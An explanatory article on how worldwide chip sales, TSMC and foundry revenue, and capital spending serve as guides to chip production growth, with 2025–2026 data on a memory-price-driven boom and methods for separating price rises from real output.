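# Semiconductor revenue, foundry revenue and capital spending as guides to how fast chip production can grow

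## Why forecasters look at chip industry growth, and the terms they use

The semiconductor industry makes the chips inside computers, phones, cars and data centres. Customers spent $793 billion on them in 2025, according to a preliminary count by the market research firm Gartner (2026), and nearly a third of that went on processors, fast memory and networking parts for AI. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, leaders at most of the major AI companies have publicly said they want more of these chips than they can get. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast output could rise if buyers would pay for far more.

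The growth rate of chip production matters because most forecasts of AI progress rest on forecasts of computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing by a factor of four to five each year, while the world's installed stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 2.3. Both rates can hold for a while because a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the stock, but the largest run's share would roughly double each year and reach 100% within about five to seven years. Long before then, growth in chip production would limit growth in training compute, so a compute forecast implies a chip production forecast even if it doesn't state one.

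Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they ship. Worldwide chip sales, the revenue of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the industry's capital spending are public, but they are measured in dollars. A dollar figure goes up when factories ship more, but also when prices rise or buyers switch to more expensive products. In an extreme case, chip sales in the first half of 2026 were 102% higher than a year earlier, and rising memory prices caused much of the increase.

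### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that for modern chips usually measures 300 mm (12 inches) across. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer over months. This forms a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, which machines then cut apart. One wafer holds a few dozen of the largest AI dies or several hundred phone processors. The industry counts factory output in wafers because the number of chips per wafer depends on the size of each die.

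A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a label such as 5 nm, 3 nm (N3 at TSMC) or 2 nm (N2). The label once referred to a physical dimension and is now mostly just a name, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. Printing the finest layers requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes.

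Few AI chip designers own a chip factory, or fab. Those without one, such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, are called "fabless". They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the largest foundry and makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Huawei is the main big designer that doesn't use TSMC, because US export controls cut it off, and it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. A company that both designs and manufactures chips, such as Intel or Samsung, is called an integrated device manufacturer (IDM).

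TSMC makes the part of an AI chip that computes, called the logic die. The other large class of chip is memory, which stores data. Its two main kinds are DRAM, the fast working memory that loses its contents without power, and NAND flash, which keeps them. Makers sell most memory as a commodity, and its price swings widely. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM dies stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

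The last major step is advanced packaging. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), joins one or more logic dies and several stacks of HBM into a single package, which is what people usually mean by an AI chip. Making it requires TSMC's logic fabs, the memory makers' fabs and TSMC's packaging lines, so output grows only as fast as the slowest of them.

Counting packages also has a drawback, because a new AI chip does far more work than an old one. Analysts therefore often convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would supply the same computing power. The two measures can show very different growth even over three months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Its shipments doubled to two million in H100-equivalents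 because the mix had shifted to more powerful models.

### What the three dollar indicators count

Figures for worldwide chip sales come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit body that chip companies set up in 1986. Its 49 member companies submit their revenue, and WSTS adds estimates for non-members, according to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade body, announces the totals.

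The definitions are narrower than "chip sales" suggests. WSTS's *Semiconductor Industry Green Book 2018* (2019) counts what chip companies bill to end customers, to distributors and to their own divisions that make end products. It values these shipments at actual sales prices, or at a comparable market price when a chip moves within one company. It covers only "non-captive" makers, meaning those that sell to others. It assigns each sale to the place where the customer takes delivery, so a rise in sales "in the Americas" is not evidence that factories there are making more chips. The accountants who compile the numbers do not audit them. The product classification that WSTS (2017) issued for its members includes finished packaged chips, as well as bare dies or wafers if the maker has tested them to specification.

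The SIA's monthly sales figure is a three-month average, which regularly misleads newcomers. SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 15.8% from Q2 to Q3* (2025) gives September sales as $69.5 billion, which is a third of the $208.4 billion it gives for the third quarter. A sudden jump in sales therefore takes three months to show fully in the series, so turning points look gentler and later than they were.

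WSTS collects data on units as well as revenue, and dividing revenue by units gives the average selling price (ASP). A rising ASP can reflect a shift to better products as well as inflation. The price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the computation a buyer got per dollar rose seventeenfold over the same years. Unit counts are also a poor measure of memory output, because each generation of memory chip stores more than the one before. The usual measure of real output in memory is bit growth, the yearly rise in the number of bits shipped.

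Gartner compiles its own total from the revenue of individual vendors. Its coverage seems to differ slightly from that of WSTS, since Gartner's table for 2025 ranks Apple ninth, with $24.6 billion, although Apple puts its chips into its own devices. Gartner also raised its January estimate of 2025 revenue from $793 billion to $809 billion by the time it published a new forecast in August 2026. A 2% revision matters little when the market is growing by a fifth or more each year, but it is safer to calculate growth from two figures in the same edition of the same publisher's data.

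The second indicator, TSMC's revenue, comes from the company's accounts. It consists mostly of what designers pay for processed wafers, plus packaging and some other services. Since almost every leading AI chip passes through TSMC, its revenue is more closely tied to AI hardware than total chip sales are, though it also includes phone processors and many other products. Totals for the whole foundry market need more careful interpretation. For instance, the 22% growth for 2025 in TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) covers foundry sales by IDMs as well as by "pure-play" foundries, which do only foundry work.

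The third measure is capital expenditure, or capex, which is what companies spend on factories and equipment. Companies report it in their accounts and often announce plans for the year ahead. Capex adds capacity only after a delay. SEMI, the trade association of the companies that supply chip factories, publishes a related worldwide series on what toolmakers bill their customers each month. It compiles the series from its own members and those of its Japanese counterpart. SEMI's *Billings Report* is a narrower series that covers toolmakers headquartered in North America, with categories from wafer processing and mask making to assembly, packaging and test. Billings leave out most of the cost of land and buildings, so they track the machinery part of capex. SEMI (2026) reported that billings were 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

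### One dollar, counted three times

Adding semiconductor revenue, foundry revenue and capital spending together would overstate the size of the industry, because the price of finished chips already includes the cost of foundry work.

Suppose a fabless designer pays a foundry $100 for wafers and sells the resulting chips for $222. Chip sales are $222. The foundry's $100 is already in there, and a total of $322 would count it twice. The proportions come from IC Insights' *Using "Final Market Value", TSMC Became the Largest Semiconductor Supplier* (2013), in which the market research firm tried to work out how much of the chip market foundries stood behind. If the designer's gross margin (the share of the selling price left after the cost of the goods) is *m*, then

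final sales = foundry revenue ÷ (1 − *m*).

IC Insights assumed an average margin of 55% for foundry customers, which gives a multiplier of 2.22, and 57% for TSMC's customers, which gives 2.33. These numbers are old, and the formula treats the foundry's bill as the designer's entire cost. The designer of an AI chip also has to pay for HBM, so the formula would underestimate the ratio of final sales to foundry revenue.

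The publishers' rules are consistent with this. Ordinary WSTS membership is for companies that design and sell chips under their own names, so a manufacturer that acts as a foundry can only subscribe to the data. TSMC is missing from Gartner's list of the ten largest vendors, although its revenue is easily large enough. IC Insights excluded pure-play foundries from its supplier ranking for 2021 but accepted a small amount of double counting from IDMs' foundry work.

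Foundry revenue in turn covers capex. When TSMC buys a lithography machine, it recovers the cost over several years through the price of wafers, and its customers recover what they pay for wafers through the price of chips. This overlap affects ratios of capex to revenue as well as sums of the three measures. In 2013 IC Insights expected TSMC to invest $10.0 billion and Intel $11.0 billion. TSMC appears to invest much more heavily relative to reported revenue, but the ratios aren't directly comparable because Intel's revenue included the full selling price of its chips, while TSMC's included only what its customers paid it to make theirs.

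### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in output over several years. At a constant yearly rate *g*, a quantity doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.6 |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 3.1 |
| 45% | 1.9 years | 6.4 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32 |

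AI forecasters tend to write growth as a multiple, while the chip industry writes it as a percentage. Growth of 100% a year is 2× a year, and growth of 150% is 2.5×. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown 2.5× a year since 2024, which means they double about every nine months.

Quarterly growth rates also need converting to annual rates. Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reported SIA data showing that sales were 24.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Four such quarters in a row would raise sales by 137%, since 1.241⁴ is about 2.37.

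The standard summary of growth over longer periods is the compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would turn the first value into the last. Over *n* years, it equals (end ÷ start)^(1/*n*) − 1. The CAGR doesn't show how growth varied from year to year. For example, Gartner's August forecast has the chip market growing from $809 billion in 2025 to $1,940 billion in 2027, a CAGR of 55%, with growth of 92% in the first year and 25% in the second.

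### Demand-limited and supply-limited growth

A growth rate also means different things depending on what was limiting growth. Suppose a fab has the equipment to process 100,000 wafers a month, which is its capacity. If customers order only 70,000, its utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is 70%. If orders then rise by 20%, output grows by 20% to 84,000 wafers, and prices need not move much because the fab can use idle machines. This growth is demand-limited, meaning that customers' orders determined the rate. Output would have grown by 40% if orders had risen by that much.

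Next, orders jump to 130,000. The fab can make only 100,000, 19% more than the 84,000 it made before, until the owner installs more machines. Customers bid against one another for the wafers, and the price goes up. Growth is now supply-limited, meaning that its pace depends on how quickly the owner can expand. The two growth rates, 20% and 19%, are almost identical, but the factory's capacity limited only the second. Revenue may have grown far more than 19%, since each wafer now costs more.

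An industry can be short of capacity at one step of production and have spare capacity at another. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory were therefore probably the main bottlenecks that year, and AI designers could in principle still outbid phone makers for logic wafers. Logic supply has been tightening since. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a later stage in which several product lines moved to TSMC's 3 nm node at about the same time and demand for 3 nm wafers grew faster than TSMC's capacity.

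## Growth of worldwide chip sales

Worldwide chip sales rose from about $26 billion in 1986, the year WSTS was founded, to $796 billion in 2025. That is a thirtyfold increase, or about 9% a year, not adjusted for inflation. Sales grew by about 21% a year until 1995, when they reached $144 billion, and by about 6% a year over the next thirty years.

Any long-run growth rate for chip sales depends heavily on the start and end years. Sales grew 5.6% a year from 2000 to 2025, but 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2025, because 2000 was a peak ($204 billion) and 2001 a trough ($139 billion). If 2026 sales match the latest WSTS forecast, the annual rate since 2000 will rise to 8.7%.

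### Booms and slumps before 2026

The industry has had a boom every few years, and a slump or a flat year has followed each one. These are the best-known booms in the WSTS annual totals:

| Boom year | Growth in sales | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 46% | down 17% in 1985 |
| 1995 | 42% | down 9% in 1996 |
| 2000 | 37% | down 32% in 2001 |
| 2010 | 32% | flat in 2011, down 3% in 2012 |
| 2017 | 22% | up 14% in 2018, down 12% in 2019 |
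| 2021 | 26% | up 3% in 2022, down 8% in 2023 |

Some of these booms were partly recoveries. Sales had fallen for two years before 2010, so the 32% jump left them only about 20% above their 2008 level. After the 2001 crash, sales didn't pass their 2000 level until 2004.

Growth in the best years also slowed as the market got larger, from 46% in 1984 to between 20% and 30% in 2017 and 2021. Annual growth in dollar sales has since far exceeded 25 to 30%, which a forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have taken from this record as about the most a mature chip industry would achieve.

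The most recent slump began in 2022. Sales that October were $46.9 billion, 4.6% lower than a year earlier, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 0.3% Month-to-Month in October* (2022). Annual sales fell to $527 billion in 2023, then rose 20% in 2024. Memory led the recovery, growing 79% while logic grew 21%, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025).

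### The record year of 2025

The first full count for 2025 appeared in SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*. Jewell (2026) pointed out in *AI Drives Strong Semiconductor Market in 2025-2026* that this was the strongest growth since 2021. WSTS later raised the total to $795.6 billion and the growth rate to 26.2%, which equals the 2021 rate. Growth sped up towards the end of the year, with fourth-quarter sales of $236.6 billion, 37.1% more than a year earlier.

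Logic, the category that includes AI processors, added $84 billion to chip sales in 2025. This was about half of the total increase, based on the product figures in WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) and its forecast from the previous December. Memory added $65 billion. All other products together added $17 billion, although sales of discrete semiconductors (single components such as power transistors) fell slightly. AI was already driving the market, but the industry had grown at this rate before.

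### Sales in 2026

Worldwide chip sales were $702 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). Third-quarter sales were $517.7 billion, about two and a half times those of the third quarter of 2025 and, according to SIA, 24.1% more than those of the second quarter. That increase implies second-quarter sales of about $417 billion, and subtracting these from the first-half total gives about $285 billion for the first quarter.

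| Quarter | Sales ($ billion) | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 208 | 16% |
| Q4 2025 | 237 | 14% |
| Q1 2026 | about 285 | about 20% |
| Q2 2026 | about 417 | about 46% |
| Q3 2026 | 518 | 24% |

The split between the first two quarters of 2026 is approximate because later revisions may have moved sales between them, but it agrees with a statement by SIA's president, Michael Robbins, that sales had grown by more than 20% in each of three consecutive quarters. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) quotes the statement and reports September sales of $172.6 billion, against $69.9 billion a year earlier. The rise extended beyond buyers of AI data centres in the United States. September sales rose 192% in the Americas and 73% in Japan, the slowest-growing region.

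By the autumn of 2026, year-on-year growth in chip sales was still rising, but month-on-month growth was slowing. Sales were up 104.1% on a year earlier in May, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 9.2% Month-to-Month in May*, then 144.3% in August, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026), and 146.8% in September. The increase reached 149.9% in October, in the SIA data reported by IT之家's *SIA & WSTS：全球半导体产业连续 20 个月扩张，10 月销售额环比增长 5.9%* (2026). Month-on-month growth fell from 9.2% in May to about 8% in August and September, and to 5.9% in October. Twelve months at May's pace would raise sales by about 190%, while twelve at October's pace would raise them by about 100%. The year-on-year rate was still climbing because it included the spring surge. The monthly rate is the better guide to how fast sales were growing by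 October, although it is also smoothed by a three-month average.

### Memory and everything else

Most of the growth in chip sales in 2026 came from memory. Gartner's August forecast splits the market into memory and everything else. WSTS's autumn forecast, as reported in EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026), can be split similarly, with logic shown separately. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

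| | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gartner, August 2026** | | | | |
| Memory | 220.1 | 837.3 | 617.2 | 280% |
| Everything else | 589.0 | 717.9 | 128.9 | 22% |
| Total | 809.0 | 1,555.2 | 746.2 | 92% |
| **WSTS, autumn 2026** | | | | |
| Memory | 230.0 | 1,023.3 | 793.3 | 345% |
| Logic | 299.5 | 464.5 | 165.0 | 55% |
| Everything else | 266.1 | 315.4 | 49.3 | 19% |
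| Total | 795.6 | 1,803.2 | 1,007.6 | 127% |

Memory accounts for $617 billion (83%) of the $746 billion increase in chip sales in Gartner's figures, and for 79% of the increase in WSTS's. In both sets of figures, memory grows from less than a third of the market in 2025 to more than half in 2026. Much of the increase came from higher prices, as Gartner acknowledges in its commentary on the "memory pricing cycle."

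If memory sales had stayed at their 2025 level, the WSTS forecast for 2026 would come to about $1,010 billion, 27% more than in 2025. That is about the growth a good year like 2021 or 2025 brings, so memory accounts for almost all of the forecast growth above that rate.

Gartner and WSTS disagree more about the non-memory market. Gartner forecasts 22% growth, while WSTS's forecasts for logic and all other non-memory products combine to 38%. The forecasts' dates probably explain most of the gap. In June, WSTS forecast 25% growth for the non-memory market, close to Gartner's August figure, and it then raised its estimate for logic by $53 billion. Logic sales had already risen 45% in the first half, so growth of 55% for the full year implies faster growth in the second half. The later figure of 38% is therefore the better estimate of how much spending on non-memory chips grew in 2026, and 22%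 is probably too low.

Growth was also uneven outside memory. In the June forecast, sales of microprocessors and related chips were to grow 20%, analog chips (which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage) 10%, discrete semiconductors 8% and sensors 3%. Makers of cars and industrial machinery would have seen little of the boom in their own chip orders, apart from memory.

### Why the WSTS and Gartner totals differ

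Gartner's total for 2025, a completed year, is $13 billion higher than WSTS's, a gap of less than 2%. Gartner counts $10 billion less in memory sales but $23 billion more in sales of everything else, so the two differences partly cancel out.

Neither publisher reconciles its figures with the other's, but Apple may well be the main cause of the non-memory gap. Gartner counts $24.6 billion for Apple's in-house chips, which WSTS's rules seem to leave out. That amount is very close to the size of the gap, though the match could be a coincidence. The memory gap is harder to explain. The two publishers may classify different products as memory, or assign sales near the end of a year to different periods.

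For 2026 the gap is much larger, at $248 billion, mostly because of timing rather than definitions. Gartner published in August and WSTS at the start of December, after another quarter of fast growth.

Gaps this large distort growth rates when sources are mixed. Comparing WSTS's 2026 memory forecast with Gartner's 2025 figure gives growth of 365%, 20 percentage points more than WSTS's own rate. Mixing editions from the same source also distorts growth rates. In December 2025, WSTS forecast growth of 26% for 2026, from an estimated $772 billion to $975 billion. Growth to $975 billion from the actual 2025 total of $796 billion would have been less than 23%.

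### How the forecasts for 2026 changed

Market researchers from WSTS's member companies meet each May and November to produce its forecast. They work for the firms that make the chips, so their forecasts should be about as well informed as any. Other forecasts at the time were similar. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) also forecast growth of 26%, although from a higher base, and SIA expected sales of roughly $1 trillion.

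| Date | Publisher | Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | WSTS | 975 | 26% |
| February 2026 | TechInsights | 1,047 | 26% |
| June 2026 | WSTS | 1,511 | 90% |
| Summer 2026 | WSTS (recalculation) | 1,655 | 108% |
| August 2026 | Gartner | 1,555 | 92% |
| December 2026 | WSTS | 1,803 | 127% |

The summer figure is the June forecast updated with actual second-quarter sales. WSTS left its assumed growth rates for later quarters unchanged. The update added $144 billion, so the June forecast had been well below actual sales even for the quarter in which WSTS published it.

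Between December 2025 and December 2026, WSTS raised its forecast for 2026 by $828 billion. Memory accounts for $729 billion of that, or 88%. The memory forecast rose to three and a half times its earlier level, while the forecast for all other chips rose only about 15%. The December 2025 forecast was therefore a tolerable guide to the non-memory market but not to memory. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports that WSTS again named AI-related memory demand as the main reason for its latest upgrade, but logic's share of the revisions has been growing and reached 18% of the increase between the June and December 2026 forecasts.

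Chip sales were hard to predict even in the very near term. When WSTS published its 2025 forecast in December of that year, sales for the first three quarters were known and the fourth quarter was two-thirds over. The forecast implied fourth-quarter sales of about $217 billion, but the first count was $237 billion, 9% higher.

The forecasts tend to be too low in a boom and too high when a slump arrives. WSTS (2024) expected sales of $687 billion in 2025, but actual sales were 16% higher. In mid-2022 WSTS still expected growth of about 5% in 2023, but sales fell by 8%. The forecasters seem to assume that recent conditions will continue, with some return towards ordinary growth, so they miss both the size of a boom and when it ends.

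Longer-range forecasts have been no more accurate. For years, analysts expected the market to reach $1 trillion around 2030, according to TechInsights' *The Semiconductor Industry's Trillion-Dollar Milestone* (2026). Sales exceeded that amount in the first eight months of 2026. At the end of August 2026, a SEMI executive said the market would be worth more than $2 trillion by 2030, according to Focus Taiwan's *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026). Three months later, WSTS forecast $2.6 trillion for 2027.

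The 2027 forecast is 44% above the 2026 forecast, with memory sales above $1.5 trillion and logic sales near $700 billion. Two-thirds of that growth would appear in the annual totals even if sales stopped rising at the end of 2026. Subtracting the first three quarters from the 2026 forecast leaves about $584 billion for the fourth, which is plausible because October's average would have to rise by only about 3% in each of the next two months. Four quarters at $584 billion would come to $2.3 trillion, 29% more than in 2026.

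The forecast assumes no slump in 2027, but sales fell or were flat in the year after the booms of 1984, 1995, 2000 and 2010. If sales fell by 32% in 2027, as they did in 2001, they would total about $1.2 trillion, less than half of what WSTS expects but still about 50% more than in 2025.

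## Separating price rises from increases in output

Economists split revenue growth into price, quantity and mix effects, where mix is the shift between cheaper and more expensive products. Written as factors (1.2 for growth of 20%), they multiply together:

revenue factor = price factor × quantity factor × mix factor.

Suppose a memory maker sells 90 ordinary modules at $10 and 10 premium modules at $50, for revenue of $1,400. A year later it charges 20% more for both and sells 88 ordinary and 22 premium modules. Revenue is now $2,376, or 1.70 times as much. The price factor is 1.20, and the quantity factor is 1.10 because the maker sold 110 modules instead of 100. The remaining factor of 1.29 comes from the change in mix, as premium modules went from a tenth of the modules sold to a fifth.

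The three growth rates (20%, 10% and 29%) add up to 59%, but revenue grew by 70%, so it isn't obvious how much of the growth to credit to each. Logarithms solve this by turning the multiplication into addition:

ln(revenue factor) = ln(price factor) + ln(quantity factor) + ln(mix factor).

In the example, 0.53 = 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.25. Price therefore accounts for 34% of the growth, quantity for 18% and mix for 48%.

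The same arithmetic works for the whole chip industry. Bajarin (2026) estimates in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* that the number of chips sold will rise by only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price per chip rises by nearly 185% and revenue by about 260%. On a logarithmic basis, more units would account for about a fifth of the revenue growth. The rest would come from some combination of higher prices for comparable chips and a shift toward better ones, which are usually hard to tell apart and which the estimate doesn't separate.

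### Why prices rise before output

A new fab takes years to build, so a jump in demand hardly changes how much the industry can make at first. Suppose memory makers are running every factory at full capacity and selling 100 units a year at $1 each. Buyers then want 50% more at any given price, and continue to do so. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, meaning a 1% price rise cuts purchases by about 0.5%. The price in dollars that matches demand to supply is then (demand factor ÷ output factor)², where each factor is measured relative to its starting level.

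| | Output | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100 | $1.00 | $100 |
| Year 1, no new capacity | 100 | $2.25 | $225 |
| Year 2, some new capacity | 120 | $1.56 | $188 |
| Year 3, enough new capacity | 150 | $1.00 | $150 |

Revenue more than doubles in the year when output doesn't grow, and falls in both years when output grows. The elasticity is invented, but extra output lowers revenue whenever elasticity is below 1 and demand has stopped growing. Someone who used revenue as a guide to output would get the direction of change wrong in every year of the example.

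Demand for memory was still growing in late 2026. On its October earnings call, SK Hynix told analysts that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). When supply is fixed, higher prices determine which buyers go without. The company expected high memory prices and shortages to reduce shipments of PCs and mobile devices, while data centres took more memory.

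### Average prices and price indexes

In the example of the two modules, the average selling price (ASP) rises from $14 to $21.60, or 54%, although no product's price rises by more than 20%. ASP therefore overstates inflation when buyers move to better products and understates it when they move to cheaper ones.

A matched-model index removes the effect of shifts in product mix by following the price of the same product from one period to the next and averaging the changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for microprocessors in its Producer Price Index (PPI), the official measure of the prices that producers charge. The method works well if old products compete with new ones on price. The seller then has to discount an old chip when a better one arrives at the same price, and the index falls.

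*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that changes in the list prices of Intel's desktop processors stopped being a reliable measure of price declines in the 2000s. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the list prices of all the chips it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20% of later ones. New chips kept getting better, but old ones stayed on the list at their original prices, so an index built from those prices barely fell. Intel may have changed its pricing strategy, or it may have begun to publish list prices that had less to do with what customers paid. Outsiders can't tell which, because Intel doesn't release transaction prices for individual chips.

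Their alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then measures how the price of a given quality changes. A simple version fits the equation

ln(price) = *a*ₜ + *b* × ln(performance) + error

to chips sold in different years. The term *a*ₜ is the price level in year *t* after allowing for performance, and its change from year to year gives the index. Suppose a $300 chip stays on sale at $300 while a new one with 40% more performance also costs $300. A matched-model index shows no change, but the price of a unit of performance has fallen by 29% for anyone who buys the new chip.

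From 2009 to 2013, the official PPI for microprocessors fell by 6% a year, and the preferred hedonic index of Byrne and colleagues fell by 42% a year. If spending on these processors had been constant, dividing it by the PPI would give growth in real output of about 6% a year, and dividing it by the hedonic index would give 72%. After four years, measured output would be 1.3 times its starting level with the PPI and almost nine times with the hedonic index.

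Hedonic indexes depend on how the researcher measures quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical characteristics such as clock speed (the number of cycles a processor runs per second) instead of performance test scores, the decline in their index slowed sharply after 2004, much as it did in the PPI. Clock speeds had stopped rising because the chips were getting too hot, and Intel was improving performance by putting several processor cores on each chip. The study covers only desktop processors, and before 2004 the PPI fell even faster than the hedonic indexes.

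Even a perfect price index wouldn't show how quickly technology or factories were improving, because prices also include profit. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, suggested that changes in Intel's profit margins might explain part of the fall in its prices. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned researchers against linking chip prices to the pace of technology "even over moderately long periods".

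Matched-model price indexes work better for memory than for processors, because several companies sell the same standard memory modules for years and the prices change constantly. However, the most widely quoted memory prices aren't the ones most buyers are paying at the time.

### Silicon area

Measuring physical quantities avoids the need for a price index. SEMI publishes the total area of the blank silicon wafers that chipmakers receive. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so the 3,573 million square inches that SEMI (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about 33 million such wafers.

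Silicon wafer shipments in the first quarter were 3,275 million square inches, up 13.1% from a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026). Second-quarter shipments were up 7.4%. Over the first half, the area shipped grew by 10%, while WSTS recorded growth of 102% in all chip sales and 305% in memory sales. Sales per square inch of silicon therefore rose from about $56 to about $103. On a logarithmic basis, extra silicon accounts for only about 14% of the growth in sales. The remaining 86% comes from higher prices, better technology and a shift towards products that earn more per square inch.

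Silicon area had also grown slowly in 2025, when chip sales set a record. SEMI (2026) reported that it rose 5.8% to 12,973 million square inches, while wafer makers' revenue fell 1.2% to $11.4 billion. The price of a square inch of blank silicon therefore fell by almost 7%. A shortage of raw wafers can't have held back chip production that year, or wafer makers would have been able to charge more.

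Before memory prices rose sharply, the industry was planning for similar growth in wafer area. SEMI (2025) forecast that area would reach a record 15,485 million square inches in 2028, which works out at 6.5% a year from its estimate for 2025. The 10% growth in early 2026 was faster than that, but far slower than the growth in sales.

Silicon area has two main weaknesses as a measure of output. First, wafer deliveries may not match chip output in the same period, because chipmakers can build up or draw on stocks of blank wafers, and a wafer that arrives in March may not become finished chips until summer. Second, the measure gives every square inch of silicon the same weight, although a square inch of the most advanced AI processor needs far more work and much scarcer machines than a square inch of power transistors.

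### Bits, transistors and computing power

For memory, growth in the number of bits produced partly separates output from price, since buyers mostly want storage capacity. Bits can grow much faster than wafers because a newer process stores more bits on the same area. A company can therefore increase bit output by converting existing lines as well as by building new ones. Micron said in December 2025 that its newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, would be the main source of its DRAM bit growth in 2026, and that a new process would do the same for NAND.

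Processor output can be measured in several ways, which give different growth rates. From 1994 to 2014, Intel took an average of 1.9 years to shrink the width of its chips' smallest features by 30%, according to Byrne and colleagues. Each such shrink halves the area a component needs, so a wafer of constant size could hold about 45% more transistors each year. From 2004 to 2013, processor performance on standard tests rose by 29% a year, while clock speed hardly rose. A fab that processed the same number of wafers every year could have reported output growth of zero, 29% or 45%, depending on whether it counted wafers, performance or transistors.

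The measures are just as far apart in the current boom:

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area shipped | First half of 2026, on a year earlier | 10% |
| NAND bits | 2026, SK Hynix's estimate for the market | high teens |
| DRAM bits | 2026, SK Hynix's estimate for the market | mid-20s |
| Worldwide chip sales | First half of 2026, on a year earlier | 102% |
| AI computing capacity added per quarter | Since 2024, yearly rate (Epoch AI) | 150% |

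Which of these growth rates to use depends on the question. Wafers are the right unit for asking how quickly the industry can expand its factories, because buildings and machines limit how many can be made. Computing power is what matters for training AI models, and it can grow much faster than wafers as long as designs and processes improve and AI takes a larger share of supply. It is a mistake to apply a growth rate in one unit to a limit in another, for instance by arguing that fabs can double their output each year because AI computing power has doubled each year.

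### Profit margins and full factories

If a company doesn't publish its output, its gross margin, *g*, can help to reveal how much of its revenue growth came from prices. If the cost of making each unit stays the same, then

price factor = (1 − old *g*) ÷ (1 − new *g*).

Micron's revenue in the quarter to 3 September 2026 was $54.2 billion, against $11.3 billion a year earlier, and its gross margin rose from 45.7% to 87.0%, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). The formula gives a price factor of 0.543 ÷ 0.130, or about 4.2. The same figures imply that Micron spent about $6.1 billion making the goods it sold in the earlier quarter and about $7.1 billion in the later one. This cost rose by only 15%, while revenue rose by 379%. Micron's fiscal year ended about a week later in 2026 than in 2025, so a longer quarter may explain part of the rise in cost.

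The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the cost per bit stayed constant. New processes normally reduce that cost, in which case output grew by more than 15%. If the cost per bit had fallen by 10%, output would have grown by about 27% and the price factor would be 3.8 instead of 4.2. A shift towards products that are harder to make, such as HBM, would raise unit costs. Neither adjustment changes the conclusion that revenue grew mainly because prices rose, since almost all of the increase in revenue became profit. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) also attributes the 87% margin to rising memory prices.

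Micron's unit for phones and PCs is an even clearer case. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* points out that it was the only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. Yet it had the highest operating margin in the company, and its revenue grew by about 14% on the quarter. Because the unit sold fewer bits, changes in price and product mix must explain more than all of that growth.

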